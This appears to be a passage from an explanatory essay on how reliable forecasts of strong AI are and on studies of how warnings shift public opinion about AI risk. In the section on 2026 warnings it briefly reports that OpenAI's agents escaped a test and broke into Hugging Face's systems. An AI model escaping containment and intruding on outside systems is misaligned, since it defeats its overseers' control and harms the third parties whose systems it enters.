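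In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for strong AI moved earlier, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. If researchers always predicted strong AI in twenty years, the date would have moved a year later every year. A sceptic can point out that 2042 was 18 years away when the researchers answered, which is close enough to twenty to be suspicious. She will have a much stronger case if researchers surveyed in 2034 still expect to wait 18 years.

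### Forecasts that were too late

Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took forty. By 1989, people who knew the field well were making the opposite mistake. David Levy asked participants at that year's World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human champion. Of the 43 whose answers MIRI lists, 13 guessed too early, one correctly named 1997, and 29 guessed too late, including one who said "never". Kurzweil came very close to the right year by extending the trend in computer chess.

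Forecasters have recently underestimated AI by more. The 2022 tournament that included the question about what Nick Bostrom would say about AGI also had questions that would be settled much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the tournament's superforecasters and experts assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

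| Result reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' four errors are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated language models was likely to be wrong about all four. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

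The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000. Their underestimate of AI progress is therefore harder to dismiss as general caution about new technology.

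The institute also found that the more accurate forecasters did not differ from the others in their views about the risks humanity faces by 2100. A layperson therefore can't yet use short-term scores to work out whom to believe about the end of the century.

### What the errors imply for 2100

Experts' poor record at forecasting strong AI is unsurprising. Armstrong and Sotala summarise research showing that experts do well when a task repeats and they quickly find out whether they were right. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about when strong AI will arrive. Progress that depends on new ideas is especially hard to predict. MIRI gives the example of the mathematician David Hilbert, who said in the early 1920s that everyone in his audience would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see one of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see one of a certain fact about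 the number $2^{\sqrt{2}}$. A mathematician proved the third a few years later, Fermat's last theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproven.

Errors that go both ways make a date less certain, but they have a smaller effect on the probability for 2100. The answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply an even chance of AGI by about 2057, 31 years from now. Suppose that such forecasts are typically too early by a factor $b$, and that after correcting for this, about two thirds of them are right to within a factor $k$. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then

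$$P(\text{by the end of } 2100) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln\left(\frac{74}{31b}\right)}{\ln k}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its middle.

| How much too early forecasts typically are | Two thirds right within a factor of 2 | Two thirds right within a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90% | 73% |
| 2 times | 60% | 55% |
| 4 times, like Simon's chess forecast | 23% | 35% |
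| 10 times | 2% | 15% |

Every figure gets closer to 50% from the left column to the right. So a layperson who thinks forecasters are hopeless, but no more likely to be early than late, should still give strong AI a better than even chance. To go below 50%, she has to think forecasters are consistently too early, by a factor of more than about 2.4. The predictions of AI's founders support that view, but the 2022 tournament is evidence against it.

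To reach 3%, she would need to be fairly sure that the wait will be nearly ten times as long as today's forecasters expect. That is possible, since the wait that Good put at 16 years has already lasted 64, and nobody knows when it will end. But distrusting forecasts is a poor reason to be confident that they are so far out. MIRI said in 2013 that nobody should be 70% sure that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% sure that it was more than 100 years away. Anyone who follows that advice gives it at least a 30% chance within a century.

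### Companies that warn about their own products

In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion from investors to pay for research towards AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls the promise of AGI "deep hype". Unlike ordinary hype about a particular product, which fades when the product disappoints, deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague future time, so nobody can check it now and investors can go on believing it. He adds that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI, which requires it to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

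Belsunces Gonçalves explains well why companies like to talk about AGI, but is less convincing about their forecasts. He says that companies' dates often shift to suit their need for funding, but most of his examples come from different people, and the earliest and latest give nearly the same date. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In June 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said it would begin to happen in 2030.

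To judge how much weight to give an interested party's claim, a listener can ask how likely that party would be to make it if it were false. Suppose an AI company has a 95% chance of announcing that strong AI is coming if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The announcement is then only about 1.2 times as likely if true, so it should raise a 20% estimate to about 23%. If the company were equally likely to make the announcement either way, the estimate shouldn't change.

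When a company stands to gain from promising strong AI, the right response is normally to ignore the promise and look for evidence from people with less to gain, such as superforecasters. People often treat the company's interest as a sign that the claim is false, but that would make sense only if companies were more likely to promise strong AI when it wasn't coming.

Warnings are more puzzling, since companies don't normally say that their products might kill everyone. An AI company that says this may be sincere, but the warning could also help it. A product powerful enough to end the world sounds worth investing in, and strict rules might keep out smaller competitors. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Sam Altman warned the US Senate about AI's dangers in May 2023 while also backing Worldcoin, which is marketed as a way to prove one's identity in a world full of AI. Worldcoin therefore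 offers a solution to a problem that Altman's other company, OpenAI, helps create.

A warning is more likely to be sincere if the speaker gives something up by making it. Altman gave up little by testifying. OpenAI gave up sales when it dropped the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence that the company took the danger seriously. Even so, the decision is better evidence about that model than about the chance of strong AI before 2100, because an AI system can be dangerous and still fall far short of strong AI.

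Sincere insiders can also be wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools dated from early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the programmers' mistake about their own work is a reason to check what AI researchers say about theirs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

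Campaigners need similar scrutiny, because alarm brings them members and donations. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies rightly says that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. But its page on the subject gives only examples of people who underestimated the speed of progress, and doesn't mention Simon or Minsky, who overestimated it. It cites the superforecasters' 2.3% and a *New York Times* article from October 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, which suggested that a working flying machine might take a million years or more.

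### Arguments one can't check

Many people respond to a clever argument for a strange conclusion by saying they can't find the mistake but still don't believe it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends them in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex essay first published in 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously right too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks finally helped, because they were just as persuasive but their theories contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong.

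Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to someone as true ones, then her finding an argument convincing is no evidence for it, and she should keep the view she started with. He thinks this is the right policy for most people most of the time, because otherwise any swindler could talk them into anything.

One of his readers, a law student, gave the example of a 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. The student had found the legal and scientific arguments for such laws very convincing. Only one judge, Pierce Butler, dissented, and he gave no reasons. He may just have refused to accept an argument he couldn't answer.

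The policy has a drawback when the strange argument is right. Suppose a woman hears 100 convincing arguments for strange conclusions, and five are correct. She makes 95 mistakes if she believes them all and five if she rejects them all. Rejecting them is better unless missing a true one harms her, on average, more than 19 times as much as accepting a false one. Missing a true argument about strong AI could do that much harm to a student choosing a profession. Alexander points out that if everybody followed the policy, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong.

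Alexander's policy gives a sceptic about strong AI less support than it seems to. Under it, she keeps her starting view, but if she takes that from Davidson's calculation, it is a probability of about 20% rather than zero. Alexander dealt with Velikovsky by trusting professors of archaeology over cranks. If she likewise trusts AI researchers, she will find that most of those surveyed consider HLMI more likely than not this century, though they are less sure about full automation of labour. She can also reject the argument and still take a small precaution, as Maria could with her second qualification.

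Checking facts will help a non-expert judge these forecasts less than she might hope. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests had made on a popular podcast. Guests who disagreed about the risk of human extinction rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and a listener can't look up the answers to those questions.

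### Explaining a belief doesn't refute it

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis used the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be so silly, without first showing that he is wrong. Lewis named it after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver realises that he never has to refute an opponent.

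A psychological explanation of why people reject forecasts of strong AI doesn't show that the forecasts are right. Suppose a psychologist proves that a nurse rejects a forecast only because it frightens her. She would have rejected it whether it was true or false, so her opinion isn't evidence about AI either way. Similarly, if we discover that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, we should stop relying on it, but the temperature may still be 20 degrees.

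The same is true of mistakes about exponential growth. Correcting someone's arithmetic removes their reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't show that the doubling will continue.

A psychological explanation of someone's doubt is useful to people who had been relying on that person's judgement. If a woman doubts forecasts of strong AI mainly because her friends do, and then learns that they have never thought about the subject, she has lost a reason for doubt. This doesn't give her a reason to believe the forecasts, and she may have other reasons for doubt that don't depend on her friends.

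### Why believers believe

Sceptics also have many ways to explain away believers' views. Nuño Sempere is a forecaster who knows the community of people worried about AI from the inside. His main concern in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* is that people who are convinced by the case for catastrophic AI put more work into arguing about it than people who aren't. Suppose 1,000 people hear the case and 50 find it convincing. Some of the 50 spend years improving it and answering objections, while most of the other 950 move on. A newcomer then finds many polished arguments for it and a few hasty ones against it, even if the 950 were right.

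Sempere quotes a colleague who compares this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so its defenders can honestly feel that they win every debate. This imbalance makes winning debates weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the larger side is wrong. The colleague adds that defenders of evolution once had similar collections of answers to creationists. Armstrong's recount found that people working specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put it 10 to 25 years away. Selection may also help explain this, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

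Group pressure may add to this. Sempere says that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many leading AI companies and their critics are based, often become more worried about AI. They may be learning from the engineers who build it, but he thinks that separating people from their usual surroundings makes them easier to persuade of "many types of beliefs, not just true ones". He also quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. After leaving, the co-founder said that part of the workshops' hidden aim had been to make participants scared of AI. This is one former insider's account, and Sempere's own experience of this community is mostly from 2016 to 2019.

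Many people also like to think they live in momentous times. In 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 39% of US adults believed humanity was "living in the end times". Someone who expects strong AI soon can feel that her work matters more than almost anyone's in history. Some critics say that AI researchers predict strong AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die, because they hope it will save them. Armstrong and Sotala tested this idea on 55 predictions and rejected it, because only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

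Sempere thinks the believers are too confident, though he doesn't conclude that they are wrong. He describes meeting someone who was 96% sure of an AI catastrophe by 2070 but had done badly on a test of calibration. After allowing for selection and group pressure, he still puts the chance that advanced, power-seeking AI will be possible and affordable by 2070 at about 40%.

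## What has been shown to change people's minds?

A few headlines or an article about the dangers of AI can make people slightly more worried about it, at least immediately afterwards. The effect on which policies they support is less consistent, and there is hardly any evidence about the effect on their behaviour. Most of the experiments measured worry or views about extinction, so they are only indirect evidence of how to change someone's estimate of the chance of strong AI.

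### Giving people a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people become more concerned about AI when they hear that it is close. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten a wide range of jobs, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no date.

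Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that didn't. But an earlier date generally didn't make people more concerned than a later one. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than a date two years away, but they didn't test this. The three dates may also have had similar effects, with only one reaching statistical significance by chance.

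Participants also estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. These estimates were the closest any of these experiments came to measuring belief in strong AI. Reading experts' forecasts made little difference to the dates participants gave, so people seem to keep roughly the dates they already had in mind.

A small effect could still exist. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $2.8\sqrt{2/610} \approx 0.16$ standard deviations between two groups. That difference is about half the average effect of the frightening messages that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed.

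### Talk of extinction

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and making biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all have the same tone.

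In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points. The question asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe "or be capable of causing" one, so people could have given a higher rating without thinking a catastrophe was any more likely.

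The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference fell just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, about three of their 69 registered hypotheses would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if all of them were false. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

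So readers can probably worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether talk of extinction diverts research money or regulators' attention.

Other researchers have reported larger changes, but without a control group. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study in which 500 American and Dutch participants read an article or watched a video about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance of such an extinction over the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory didn't test how long the change lasted. It also campaigns to raise awareness of such risks.

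In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

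These results may exaggerate how much people changed their minds. Anyone who answers a question, listens to an hour of argument and discussion, and then gets the same question again can guess which answer the speaker hopes for. The Harvard audience had also chosen to come, and their average estimate at the start was three times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Even so, 61% of the audience gave the same answer afterwards.

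### From worry to policy

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation by Johanna at Oxford, compared frightening and hopeful messages. In the study, 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the risk, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised the share who gave the risk the highest possible rating from 2% to 9%. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

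All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which fits Witte's view that a warning needs a remedy. But people who already favour regulation may be more inclined to think it works. Each tone was represented by only one article, so some other difference between the articles could also explain the results. Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect".

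Menon and Zhang found that their forecasts did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining. One possible reason is that many Americans already have firm political views about welfare, but not about an AI agency.

Looking only at the average can also hide changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the US and Germany scientific findings about how automation was likely to affect jobs. The information made them less worried, and it increased demand for government action among some and reduced it among others, depending on what they had believed before.

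People's view of their own risk may matter more than a general forecast. Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* found that how likely workers think they are to lose their own job to automation affects the policies they prefer and what they intend to do at work. Perhaps Menon and Zhang's participants believed the forecast but didn't apply it to themselves. Many workers expect machines to take other people's jobs but not their own, so a predicted date for automating "a wide range of jobs" may leave them feeling safe.

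### Choosing a message and acting on it

Campaigners have looked for messages that would get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

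This method only ranks messages against each other, so the one in last place might still persuade people, as the extinction headlines did slightly in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public, attribute the extinction message's low rank to fear of death and people's poor grasp of exponential growth. But their test recorded only which messages people picked, not why. Someone might pass over a message about extinction because she finds it unconvincing, or because she cares more about her children's safety this year.

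Their focus groups also suggest that a popular message may not lead to political action. People cared a lot about jobs, but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaigner who wants signatures would count that as a failure, but if the aim is only to get people to take the forecast seriously, a worker who starts an evening course is a success.

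Few of these studies measured what people did. Johanna's participants reported slightly stronger intentions to read and talk about AI risk, but didn't have to follow through. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) use a better measure, signatures on real Change.org petitions, in an experiment with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, records whether participants opt in to training. Opting in is probably closer to the decisions that strong AI would affect, since signing a petition takes a minute and requires no further commitment.

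### The warnings of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Americans heard warnings about AI outside of experiments. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. That month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development.

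In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about the calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March.

That rise is too small to mean much. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September margin of error as three points. If the August poll was equally precise, the margin for the difference between them is $\sqrt{3^2+3^2} \approx 4.2$ points, so opinion may not have moved. Even if the whole rise was real and came from people who had followed the news, only about one in 23 of them, on balance, switched to a negative view. We also can't learn much from the comparison about how the break-in at Hugging Face affected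 opinion, because it happened before either poll.

Other polls don't show a jump either. In Pew's February poll, 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll that Scripps News covered in October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters worded the question differently, which could hide a modest change, but probably not a dramatic one.

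Worry had also been rising before the summer. In June, 73% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, and expected sentient AI sooner. A further small rise in September could just be part of this trend.

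Even a big jump wouldn't have shown which event caused it. In the same weeks, Americans were arguing about data centres and preparing to vote in the midterm elections. When a major event happens during a poll, pollsters can sometimes estimate its effect by comparing people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after. The two groups should be similar, and little else has time to change.

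None of these polls asked when strong AI would arrive, so people may have changed their estimates without becoming more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute could check by again asking the members of the public on its panel when AI will reliably complete eight-hour software tasks. Their earlier median answer was 2037. A new median of 2031 would be much better evidence of a change in belief than a three-point rise in disapproval.

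Campaigners are already using the break-in to make their case. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, reports on focus groups held in July and August, in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. Conservatives and liberals both responded well to a story that began with current problems such as job losses, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with future catastrophe. But the groups were small, and no similar group heard the story without the break-in, so Engagious can't tell whether including it helped.

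### Does using AI change what people expect?

People who use AI a lot may be impressed by how quickly it writes a report, or disappointed when it invents a source. The polls don't show which effect is stronger. Gallup found that frequent users are more likely to fear losing their jobs to AI. But CNA reports that 50% of college graduates use AI regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees, while worry about someone in the household losing a job to AI is fairly even across education levels. If use greatly increased worry, graduates should be more worried, unless something else makes them feel safer.

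Education may have even less effect on forecasts of timing. *When Will AI Transform Society?* found that education and gender strongly predicted how Swedes felt about AI, but made very little difference to when they expected particular developments.

The Gallup result could also arise because expectations affect use. A bookkeeper who expects AI to transform her profession has a good reason to start using it. To find out whether use changes expectations, a researcher could give a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users a leading model for three months, then ask everyone when they expect strong AI. It would also be worth giving some of the group an older model, because people who know only a weak chatbot may think AI is further behind than it is.

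### How to tell someone about the forecast

Suppose a careers adviser wants to explain the forecast honestly to a 20-year-old training as an accountant. She could explain what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel means by AGI, then give him the experts' 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 and their middle range of dates if it arrives, 2039 to 2065. She could add that nobody has a record of forecasting this far ahead, and suggest that he take some courses that would be useful outside accounting.

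This advice has four parts, and the experiments on AI messages provide some support for only one of them:

- **Say what the forecast is about.** AI Impacts has shown that wording changes researchers' own forecasts by decades, so a date without a definition can easily mislead. None of the experiments described here tested whether a definition makes listeners more likely to accept the forecast.
- **Give a range.** Menon and Zhang gave each group a single year, so they didn't test this. The evidence that people prefer narrow ranges comes from other subjects, such as government spending.
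- **Name something the listener can do.** Johanna's results give this some support, but her remedy was government regulation, not a choice of courses. The evidence from health messages is better.
- **Admit what is unknown.** Van der Bles and colleagues found that this costs little trust when the subject is something like unemployment. A forecast about AI may be different.

Menon and Zhang's results suggest that the adviser would gain little by mentioning only the earliest date to get the student's attention. She could also lose his trust. Someone who told him in 2024 that AI would replace most workers by 2026 would have a hard time getting him to listen now.
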